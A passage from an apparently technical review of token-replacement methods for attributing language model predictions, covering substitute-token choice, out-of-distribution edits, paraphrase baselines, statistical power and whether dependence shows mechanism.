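Here x_S stands for the preserved tokens and r for one way of filling the removed positions. The function f gives the model's probability of the continuation, and q(r) is the probability that the experimenter draws r. If the replacement is always a neutral symbol, q is 1 for that symbol and 0 for everything else. If it is drawn uniformly from LLaMA's vocabulary, q is 1/32,000 for each token. Two removed positions have about a billion possible fillings, so the experimenter averages over a sample of them.

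Averaging probabilities and then taking the logarithm gives a different result from averaging the logarithms. If two equally likely fillings give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the average probability is 0.0505 and its logarithm is −2.99, while the average of the two logarithms is −4.61. The first figure depends almost entirely on the filling that left the prediction most intact, so a report should state which method it uses.

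### Independent or conditional draws

The distribution q can ignore the preserved tokens or depend on them. Drawing tokens uniformly, or in proportion to their overall frequency, ignores them. A conditional draw favours tokens that fit the preserved text, so the result reads more naturally. Researchers have argued for years about whether conditional or unconditional draws are better, mostly in work on Shapley values for tabular data.

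*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for independent draws on causal grounds. When an experimenter sets one input by hand, the other inputs don't change to match it, but a conditional draw gives them the values they would probably have if the first input had only been observed. However, *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, warns that independent draws give misleading results when the inputs depend strongly on each other.

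Suppose that "air" follows "hot" 90% of the time in ordinary text but is the second token only 1% of the time overall. A simple model outputs 1 if the second token is "air" and 0 otherwise, so it ignores "hot".

With uniform draws, preserving "hot" has no effect on the output, and preserving "air" raises it from almost 0 to 1. Both results describe the model correctly. With conditional draws, preserving "hot" alone brings "air" back 90% of the time, so "hot" appears to raise the output from 0.01 to 0.9. Preserving "air" as well adds only 0.1. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the general problem that conditional draws spread credit among related inputs, including those that the model doesn't use directly.

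But the uniform draws worked well here partly because the simple model has a sensible output for "hot window". A real model may respond to such text in ways that have little to do with how it handles normal text. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends conditional draws because independent ones reflect the algebra of the model too much and the structure of the data too little. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. A different rule worked better in each of their two applications, credit risk and biology.

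Independent draws are better suited to finding out which tokens a particular model depends on, because that is a question about the model. Repetitive prompts give a second reason to use them. A substitute model that could read nineteen other copies of "Apple there is red" would very probably fill a gap before "there is red" with "Apple". It would do the same with "Answer:" in a prompt full of demonstrations. The edit would then restore the repetition it was supposed to remove, unless the experimenter hid the other copies from the substitute model.

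### Plausible substitutes

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, were among the first to use conditional draws on text. They objected to the common practice of replacing a token with the padding symbol, which normally fills out short inputs. One of their classifiers gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with the padding symbol lowered this to 0.890, although the comma expresses no sentiment.

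Their alternative, input marginalization, uses BERT to propose tokens for the gap and averages the classifier's outputs, weighting each by BERT's probability for that token. The classifier outputs 0.977 with "a" in the gap and 0.457 with "not", but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. Across 500 film reviews, neutral words had an average importance of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding symbol.

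In their main test, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens one after another and measured how quickly the classifier lost confidence. Input marginalization did best. However, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, noticed that the test also used BERT to fill the gaps. They repeated it with deletion and added leave-one-out by deletion as a competitor. These are the results for film reviews, where a lower number is better:

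| How the test removes tokens | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| BERT fills the gap | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method did better than the other when the test used its own replacement rule. Pham and colleagues then tried four other tests, including comparisons with words that people marked as important, and found no evidence that input marginalization was better than leave-one-out. In one of these tests, they removed the top-scoring 10% of tokens and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell further when the tokens were chosen by leave-one-out (74.6% against 76.2%), which suggests that those tokens were slightly more important.

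Pham and colleagues also found a flaw in the method. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Even if every other word reduced the classifier's output to zero, the average output would fall by only 0.03%. A predictable word therefore always gets a score near zero, however much the classifier depends on it. Such words still scored near zero when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

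Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, report the same pattern but interpret it differently. They don't need BERT, because they compute the conditional distribution from the language model's own probabilities with Bayes' rule:

q(r | the other tokens) ∝ p(r | tokens before) × p(tokens after | tokens before, r)

In eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, tokens with scores near zero were mostly those with few likely alternatives. Shilpika and colleagues consider this normal, since the rest of the prompt already implies such a token. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how much information a token adds to its context, but a score near zero doesn't show whether the model uses the token.

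Plausible substitutes did help in one setting that Pham and colleagues tested. LIME, another attribution method, deletes about half the tokens of a text at a time. Filling the gaps with BERT consistently improved LIME's scores in the tests with retraining, though the scores didn't agree better with human judgments. Deleting half the words often makes a sentence unreadable, which deleting one word usually doesn't. Random replacement that preserves few tokens is closer to deleting half the words, so the oddness of the text deserves more attention there than in leave-one-out.

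### Text unlike the training data

An edited prompt may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the text the model was trained on. A common objection is that a drop in performance could then come from either the missing information or the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a better argument, because for any one trained model the edit certainly caused the drop, and a model trained on edited text would be a different model.

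Their own objection is that people expect a measure of importance to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends more on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. For example, a classifier that learned the sentiment of single words never saw the mask symbol in training. If the experimenter replaces each word with the symbol, every comparison uses the model's output for the symbol, which the training data did not influence.

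Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from text for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens removed at random. Accuracy fell least when the tokens were replaced with the mask symbol or attention to them was blocked. Averaging over plausible substitutes often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues take higher accuracy as a sign that the text is less unusual for the model, but the measure is imperfect because a fluent substitute can also lower accuracy by introducing evidence for the wrong answer.

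The differences almost disappeared when the classifiers' training included texts with missing tokens. Accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points on such texts and fell by an average of 0.7 points on normal ones. This is a good solution for someone building a classifier, but it can't explain the behaviour of an existing model.

BERT's success with the mask symbol doesn't carry over to models like LLaMA, which were never trained with it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless puts mask symbols into prompts for large language models, on the grounds that they cause no out-of-distribution artifacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the symbol in a diffusion model, where it represents missing information because the model learns to fill in masked tokens.

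Measurements on one small model contradict this. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, edited film reviews and counted how many became more surprising to the model than 99% of the original reviews. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which tokens to edit:

| Edit | Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on the task |
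|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word symbol | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| Mask symbol | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Attention blocked | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Rewriting by another model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

Fine-tuning on one task makes a model less sensitive to style, so the same text can be unusual for one version of the model and not for the other. The low numbers for the fine-tuned model therefore don't show that the edits read naturally. The rewriting model had instructions to change the sentence's label, so its edits are more like contrasting words than neutral substitutes.

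Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh didn't test uniform random tokens, but a model would certainly assign these low probability on average. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their average negative log-probability is at least ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats.

### Random tokens against model-chosen ones

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, compared uniform random tokens, random tokens of the same word class and tokens proposed by RoBERTa. Their method repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the prompt and raises the scores of the replaced tokens if the predicted token becomes less probable. It stops when the model can lose the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and still rank the original prediction among its top three. The table shows ranges of averages across six GPT and OPT models:

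| Replacement | Steps before stopping | Soft-NC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by RoBERTa | 108–364 | 2.3–7.5 |
| Same word class | 1,554–2,810 | 1.7–4.7 |
| Uniform random | 3,126–4,878 | 3.9–9.4 |

Zhao and Shan chose RoBERTa and wrote that the alternatives performed poorly. Their results support this for speed but not for quality. Random tokens had the highest Soft-NC score in all six models, and no rule consistently scored best on Soft-NS. Huang and Chan's criticism of the two measures applies here too, so the scores don't show that random tokens are better either.

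Even the difference in speed is hard to interpret. The stopping rule requires the original prediction to remain after most of the prompt has been replaced. RoBERTa's proposals often keep the topic and grammar intact, which makes the rule easier to satisfy. With random tokens, the average number of steps was close to the limit of 5,000, so many runs probably never satisfied it.

### Word swaps against noise

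Replacing a token with a contrasting word can remove one specific piece of information and leave the rest of the prompt normal. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared such swaps with adding random noise to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. For example, they replaced "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", which changed the right answer from "Paris" to "Rome". They then used activation patching, which copies internal values between runs, to find the parts of GPT-2 XL that recall such facts. One group of layers stood out when they used noise, and its peak was two to five times as high as with swaps.

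A second experiment suggests why. Certain attention heads in GPT-2 small read "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and give the right name, "Mary", an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to it just as strongly. When Zhang and Nanda instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise had disrupted the process of picking a name as well as removing information.

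Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks the swaps gave the sharper peak. Still, they recommend swaps wherever possible. Random tokens are a milder intervention than noise, since each has an embedding the model was trained with and only the combination is unusual. The experiment therefore gives reason to suspect that random tokens could disrupt a model's normal processing, but it doesn't show that they do.

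Swapping one word for another removes only what distinguishes them. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so exchanging them can't show whether the prediction depends on those shared properties. The experimenter also has to know beforehand which contrast matters. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses another language model to rewrite whole concepts, such as a patient's mental state in a medical question. The resulting text is realistic, but the number of changed tokens varies between edits.

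### How much the choice can change a result

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much the replacement rule matters. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The English tasks were judging the sentiment of short and long film reviews, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

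For each text, they scored the tokens by attention or by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's embedding. They preserved the top 20% of tokens, removed the rest and recorded how much of the original prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random sets of the same size, which kept the preserved count fixed. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so random scores would average 50%.

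Basu and Chakraborty removed tokens either by deleting them or by retrieval infill, which replaces each token with one from another text in the same dataset, after excluding words that obviously indicate a label. They call infill an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but it is closer to random replacement than to plausible substitution. The tokens are common, but nothing makes them fit together, as in their example output, "gorgeous a seductive an".

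These are some of the win rates for attention scores:

| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentence pairs | 85.2% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The first row has the largest gap, 44 percentage points. Attention seems to identify the important tokens very well with deletion but does worse than chance with infill. But on the three tasks with short texts, the median gap was only 1.7 points in favour of deletion. Across all 28 combinations of model and task, changing the rule moved five win rates across 55%, the level above which Basu and Chakraborty count the scores as informative.

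Neither rule is consistently more favourable. On long reviews, infill gave the higher win rate in four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while infill preserves its length. But infill can add misleading evidence. In the sentence-pair task, for instance, words from other pairs could make two compatible sentences seem contradictory, which might explain part of the 44-point gap.

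The chosen tokens also did worse than random ones in 18 of the 56 English settings with deletion. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient scores, which often ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence above words like "gorgeous". Half of the 18 win rates were within five points of 50%, so some of these results may be due to chance, but others are clear, such as 29.5% for GPT-2 on sentence pairs. Many of these failures would have been easy to miss without the random sets, because removing almost any tokens changes the output.

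In a small test on GPT-2 with 100 short reviews, replacing tokens with neutral symbols did far worse than deleting them. The win rate for attention was 59.8% with deletion but about 13% with either the unknown-word symbol or the padding symbol. Basu and Chakraborty concluded that such symbols produce degenerate outputs in models of this type and left them out of the main experiments.

The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the replacement rule. When they changed the wording of the instruction to GPT-2, the win rate for attention on short reviews ranged from 43% to 73%. They advise using at least two replacement rules and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the result. This is sensible, but agreement between rules under a single instruction could still depend on that instruction.

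### When odd text is a problem

Odd text is hardly a concern when comparing masks on Yan and colleagues' random sentences. Every token in "Green Ou incarcer hijab ura" is already out of place, so replacing "Ou" with another random token makes the sentence no stranger. If every mask preserves the same number of tokens, any general effect of random text therefore cancels out.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a similar control to study an attack that chooses tokens to increase a model's prediction error. The control prompt replaces each token that the attack changes with a uniformly random one. Both prompts are edited in the same positions, so any difference in their effects must come from the choice of tokens.

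The problem is more serious when the experimenter compares an edited prompt with an intact one. Only the edited prompt is unnatural, so the difference in the model's output includes its reaction to unnatural text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural edits can cause unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. A single random word in an otherwise fluent prompt can also become more probable as the answer, as Niu and colleagues found with "Promotion".

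Preserving the same number of tokens in every condition doesn't always make the prompts equally strange. Replacing "Answer:" puts random tokens directly before the prediction, while replacing two words of an earlier question puts them much further back. The first edit could disrupt the prediction more simply because the random tokens are closer to it. Random tokens can also make the continuation so improbable under every mask that no differences between masks can be measured.

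For real prompts, the experimenter could therefore replace "Answer:" with random tokens and, separately, with a familiar word of the same length that normally introduces something else, such as "Author:". If both replacements lower the probability of a label by a similar amount, the strangeness of the random tokens is unlikely to explain the drop. If only the random tokens lower it, the prediction may depend on having some familiar heading there, or the random text may have disrupted the model.

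## Telling a token's effect from general sensitivity and sampling noise

A language model's output can change after almost any edit to its prompt, even one that preserves the meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that such edits lowered benchmark scores by up to about 21% and could account for as much as half of the variation in performance. So if replacing "Answer" in a prompt makes the right label less probable, the prediction may depend on that word, or any edit of that size may have a similar effect. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to make a second edit that should be harmless and measure how much it changes the output.

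### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much a comparison edit can change a conclusion. They took 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out cases where the patient's gender matters to the diagnosis. Swapping all the gendered words changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9% of cases. Having another model reword one randomly chosen sentence instead, which changed about the same share of tokens, changed the answers in 14.1%. Without this comparison, the first result could be mistaken for gender bias. If the two edits had equal effects, chance would produce a gap this large about 27% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answer less often after either edit, but slightly more often after the gender swap (7.4%) than after the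 paraphrase (6.0%).

Yang and colleagues' explanation comes from causal inference. An experimenter can only change a patient's gender by changing words, and can do so in many ways, such as changing the pronouns or replacing "male" with "female". Each edit also changes how common the words are and how the sentence fits together. If these other changes also affect the output, "the effect of gender" doesn't have a single value.

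The harmless edit has to be about as large as the edit being tested. On one of the medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% of its answers when they altered 60% of the tokens.

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. It has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four edits are swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases like "maybe", and adding colourful ones like "really". Combining these edits and questions with two Llama models and five outcome measures gives 120 tests. Only five were significant when compared with paraphrases of matched length, all of them for colourful language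 in the smaller model.

Even those five are weaker evidence than they seem, because they concern only two of the questions, and four of them come from two closely related measures. The matching also failed for some of the colourful edits, which could make a description several times longer. In those cases the paraphrases changed fewer tokens than the edit did, which biases the comparison towards finding an effect, though Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result.

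They also discuss the opposite risk, that the baseline is too strict. Rewording a patient's description can change its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, and then the "harmless" edit has a real effect that the tested edit must exceed. With only 100 descriptions, the test could also easily miss a small effect. They therefore take a failed test to mean only that the effect can't be distinguished from a paraphrase's, not that it doesn't exist. The method does detect obvious effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 points more than a paraphrase did.

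### Size and direction

Nearly all these tests compare how much two edits change the output and ignore the direction of the change. Suppose one edit always lowers the log-odds of an answer (log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability) by 0.5, while a paraphrase lowers them by 0.5 half the time and raises them by 0.5 the other half. A test that compares only the size of the changes finds no difference, even though the average effect is −0.5 for the first edit and zero for the paraphrase.

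Yang and colleagues used direction in a test on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, asked for the person's profession, and fitted

Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the log-odds of "professor" after a gender swap minus the log-odds after a paraphrase of the same biography. The direction dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the residual. The estimate of β was about −0.5, so a swap to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. This is clear evidence of gender bias, yet in Qwen3-32B the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The standard deviation of the log-odds across biographies was 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

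This result makes another of their findings less convincing, that none of the 14 differences in race, gender or age they tested in DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people, was significant when compared with paraphrases. They tested only the size of the changes, not their direction. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable answer from Llama 3.1 70B by an average of 1.00. If the paraphrases raised and lowered the log-odds about equally often, a consistent shift of 1.00 could be real and still fail such a test. Subtracting the average paraphrase shift from the 1.00 would be a better test.

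### A comparison edit for random replacement

A paraphrase can't serve as the baseline for a sentence of random tokens, which has no meaning to preserve. The experimenter can replace a different token instead. To test token i against a control token c with k tokens preserved, the procedure is:

1. Choose k − 1 of the other tokens to preserve.
2. Make one version of the prompt that also preserves i and replaces c.
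3. Make a second version that preserves c and replaces i, using the same random tokens.
4. Subtract the log-odds of the continuation in the second version from those in the first.

Both versions of the prompt preserve k tokens, so the model's general sensitivity to random text should largely cancel out in the comparison. Using the same random tokens in both versions keeps an unusual draw from affecting only one of them.

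The control token should resemble the target in kind, in how often it recurs and in its distance from the prediction. Yang and colleagues matched the number of changed tokens but not their positions. In a prompt of news articles with topic labels, "Article" matches "Answer" in kind and recurrence but is much further from the label. The last word of each article is close to the label but differs between demonstrations. Since no single token matches "Answer" in every respect, the experimenter can use both controls and report their results separately. If replacing "Answer" harms predictions more than replacing either control, neither its recurrence nor its position alone is likely to explain the result.

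The control token may also matter to the prediction. If replacing "Answer" lowers the log-odds by 1.0 and replacing "Article" lowers them by 0.6, the difference of 0.4 understates how much the model depends on "Answer". Reporting both drops along with the difference lets readers see this. Basu and Chakraborty's advice to try at least two replacement rules applies here too.

### Which outcome to measure

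The same change inside a model can look large or negligible depending on the measure. Suppose replacing a token lowers the log-odds of an answer by exactly 1, in a question with two possible answers:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Does the answer flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.973 | −0.017 | −0.017 | 0.003 | no |
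| 0.60 | 0.356 | −0.244 | −0.52 | 0.044 | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | −0.006 | −0.99 | 0.001 | no |

Probabilities alone would make the token seem about fifteen times as important in the second row as in the first. Taking logarithms solves this problem for probabilities near 0, but not for those near 1, which have little room to change. Tokens in repeated sentences often reach probabilities close to 1, so a token could lose much of its support in the prompt while its log-probability hardly changed.

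The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are by comparing each with their average. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, it detected effects far more often than flips did, because it registers changes too small to alter the answer. In one condition, where the model said "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, two other measures based on the final answers detected nothing at any effect size. But the divergence still shrinks when probabilities are near 0 or 1, as the table shows, and it doesn't show the direction of the change. It is therefore better suited to detecting whether the output changed at all than to comparing tokens across prompts where the model's confidence differs.

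*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) discusses the same choice for experiments that copy internal values between runs. It warns that a modest rise in the logit difference (the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one) can look like a sudden jump in probability. Measures such as accuracy round off every result, but can suit a final check of whether the model gets the answer right.

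In one such experiment on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect at the last token of the subject with effects elsewhere. With word swaps, the ratio was 4.33 in probability but only 1.22 in logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which effect was larger depended on the measure.

For most replacement experiments, the best main measure is the logit difference if there is an obvious wrong answer to compare with, and the log-odds if there isn't. If a hosted model doesn't return probabilities, experimenters can only measure its answers.

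### Sampling noise

Answers also vary because each token is sampled at random. If a model says "yes" to a question 90% of the time, two runs on the same unedited prompt will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases.

Yang and colleagues checked for sampling noise by drawing ten answers to every MedPerturb prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 effects were not significant when compared with paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an effect can exceed sampling noise without being specific to the intended change.

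Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the next token's probability wherever possible, which eliminates sampling noise. He advises against the common alternative of always taking the model's most probable answer, because it turns a probability of 0.51 into 1 and one of 0.49 into 0, which can increase the variation between questions. If a model has to reason at length before it answers, the remaining option is to average several answers to each question.

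Experiments that measure the probability of a preserved token, as Yan and colleagues did, have no sampling noise of this kind, but their results still vary with the sentence, the mask and the replacement tokens. In Yan and colleagues' experiment on MMLU exam questions, the plotted error range is the standard deviation across three runs. A standard deviation from three values is so imprecise that, with normally distributed results, the true one could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. If the runs also used the same questions, the range leaves out variation between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises other evaluations for this omission, since a model can give perfectly stable answers to a set of questions that happens to suit it.

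### How many prompts

Suppose the outcome is a probability that varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and replacing the target token lowers it by 0.02 more than replacing the control does. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With separate prompts for the two edits, the number needed for each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / 0.02² ≈ 3,500

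The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many prompts. With 1,000 prompts per edit, an experimenter could detect differences as small as about 0.038 this reliably. Large effects, such as the gap of 0.2 that Yan and colleagues found between adjacent and separated pairs, require far fewer prompts.

Making both edits to the same prompts helps a great deal, because some prompts give high probabilities whatever the edit, and this variation cancels when the experimenter subtracts one result from the other. If the two outcomes have a correlation of r, the number of prompts becomes

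n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.3² × (1 − r) / 0.02²

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the requirement to about 1,770 prompts, and a correlation of 0.9 to about 350. Each prompt needs two runs, so the higher correlation reduces the total from about 7,000 runs to about 700.

Wang gives a similar example for comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate error estimates, the models' scores have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

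Repeating each comparison with new masks and replacement tokens is the random-replacement equivalent of averaging answers. Suppose the true effect varies between prompts with a variance of 0.01, and different draws of the mask and replacement tokens for one prompt add a variance of 0.04. With K draws per prompt, the variance of a prompt's average is 0.01 + 0.04/K. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would require about 980 prompts with one draw each, or about 275 with ten draws each. But the second option takes 2,750 pairs of runs, nearly three times as many as the first. If the prompts are random sentences, which are easy to generate, adding new sentences is better than adding draws. Repeated draws are worthwhile when prompts are scarce, as with the 100 descriptions in MedPerturb.

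Draws from the same prompt aren't independent observations. In this example, treating the 2,750 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.004, but the correct value is 0.007. Miller describes the same mistake in reading tests with several questions about one passage. On one of these tests, accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error. The experimenter can avoid the mistake by averaging the draws for each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages.

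### Testing every token in a prompt

An experimenter who tests all forty tokens of a prompt at the 5% level will probably find something even if none of them matters. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The Bonferroni correction, which Yang and colleagues use, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With forty tokens, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00125, and detecting the same effect with the same reliability takes about 2.1 times as many prompts. Each additional outcome measure adds tests too. Yang and colleagues corrected for the 12 combinations of edit and question but not for their five measures or two models. This doesn't undermine their result, because their threshold would produce about half a false positive on average across all 120 tests. An experimenter who tried five measures and reported only the best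 would have much weaker evidence.

Picking the token with the largest estimated effect also exaggerates that effect. With 3,500 separate prompts per edit, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.007. If none of the forty tokens had any effect and the estimates were independent, the largest estimate would average about 0.015, which is three quarters of the effect the experiment was designed to find. A simple remedy is to choose the token using half the prompts and estimate its effect using the other half. The second half then needs no correction for forty tests, because only one token is tested.

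### Do other models depend on the same words?

Even a precise result may apply only to the model that produced it. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this with eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models on BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. They deleted one sentence or one word at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true". For each pair of models, they then calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line relationship with the other's would explain. These are the medians over all pairs:

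| What they compared | r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds on the intact prompts | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effects of deleting a word | 0.168 |

The models agreed fairly well about the answers but much less about which words supported them. Pooling "true" and "false" questions inflates the agreement about answers, because any two competent models will separate the two groups. Among questions with the same correct answer, that agreement falls to between 0.4 and 0.5, about the same as for sentences. The models still agreed more about which sentences supported the answers than about which words did.

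Measurement noise doesn't explain this gap. The five open models that Chlenski and colleagues ran themselves gave identical results every time, and agreement between them also fell, from 0.399 for sentences to 0.165 for words. The general sensitivity that Yang and colleagues describe may explain the gap. Deleting one word usually removes little information, so each model's particular reaction to the altered text may make up most of the effect. That reaction would repeat exactly within a model but differ between models. Chlenski and colleagues only deleted words, so their results can't test this explanation. Replacing each word in several ways and averaging the effects would test it, because agreement between models should then rise if the explanation is right.

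Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o agreed much more often on the most influential sentence when Qwen's answer depended heavily on one sentence. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the prompts by how strongly a single passage sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, the two models shared the same most influential sentence in 82% of cases, compared with 47% in the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence in 63% of cases in the top third, so some of this agreement can be reached without a model.

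Hosted models can also change between experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeated runs, but their correlation with results from about two months earlier was only 0.925. Testing a target token in one month and its control in another could lead an experimenter to mistake a model update for an effect of the token, so testing both at around the same time is safer.

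## What a changed output does and does not show about mechanism

A well-run replacement experiment supports the conclusion that the output depends on certain tokens, but only for the prompts, replacement rule and preserved count tested. Basu and Chakraborty's results, for example, changed with both the replacement rule and the texts. In GPT-2, the tokens that an attribution method ranked highest beat random sets of the same size 52.4% of the time on German texts, but only 34.1% on English film reviews translated into German.

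A claim about mechanism, such as that an induction head finds the earlier "is" and promotes the "A" that followed it, goes further than a claim about dependence. Inferring mechanism from dependence requires four extra assumptions, each of which can be false: that a token without an effect is not used, that a token with an effect is used directly, that the model processes the edited prompt as it processes the original, and that only one internal process fits the results.

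### What "would have" means for a sampled answer

Even the claim about dependence needs some care when the model samples its answers. Suppose a model says "yes" to a prompt 80% of the time and to an edited version 60% of the time. If it said "yes" to the original on one occasion, these rates alone don't determine whether it would have said "yes" to the edited prompt on that occasion.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that the experimenter should just run the model on the edited prompt. The model then answers "yes" with a probability of 60%, whatever its earlier answer was. This treats sampling as truly random, so one draw gives no information about a draw from a different distribution.

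The alternative is to keep the randomness the same. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does this for AI agents. It edits the prompt, recovers the random numbers behind the original run and generates the output again with them. The usual version, Gumbel-max sampling, adds a random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total.

Beckers objects that the result depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, and the model's probabilities don't determine that method. In the yes-or-no example, the share of runs that switch from "yes" to "no" could be anything from 20% to 40%. It is 20% if no run switches the other way, and 40% if every "no" to the edited prompt comes from a run that said "yes" to the original. Gumbel-max sampling also favours keeping the original answer. Beckers imagines a model that outputs a number from 1 to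 1,000 with equal probability under both prompts. If the first output was 1, replaying the same randomness always gives 1 again, while a new run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving 1.

Most replacement experiments measure how the distribution of outputs changes, so Beckers's approach is enough for them. Replaying the randomness is more useful for reducing noise or studying a particular incident.

### No effect, but still in use

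Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it. Similarly, when either of two tokens is enough for a prediction, leave-one-out suggests that neither contributes to it.

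In a second version, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. Researchers have found the same pattern inside language models, where "backup" attention heads take over when others stop working. Testing one component at a time then reveals the component that normally produces the output but not its backup.

An effect can also disappear partway along a causal chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, a model might correct for a misspelt word in a prompt, leaving the output unchanged even though the output depended on the correction.

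Mueller's argument is about components inside a model, and he concedes that nobody had yet shown a clear case of components in a large language model that are fully redundant at the same time. Causes usually add up, so each still has a small measurable effect, which is another reason to measure log-odds instead of counting changed answers. He also recommends testing in both directions. For tokens, this means removing "Answer:" from an intact prompt and restoring it to a prompt in which most other tokens are random.

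### An effect without direct use

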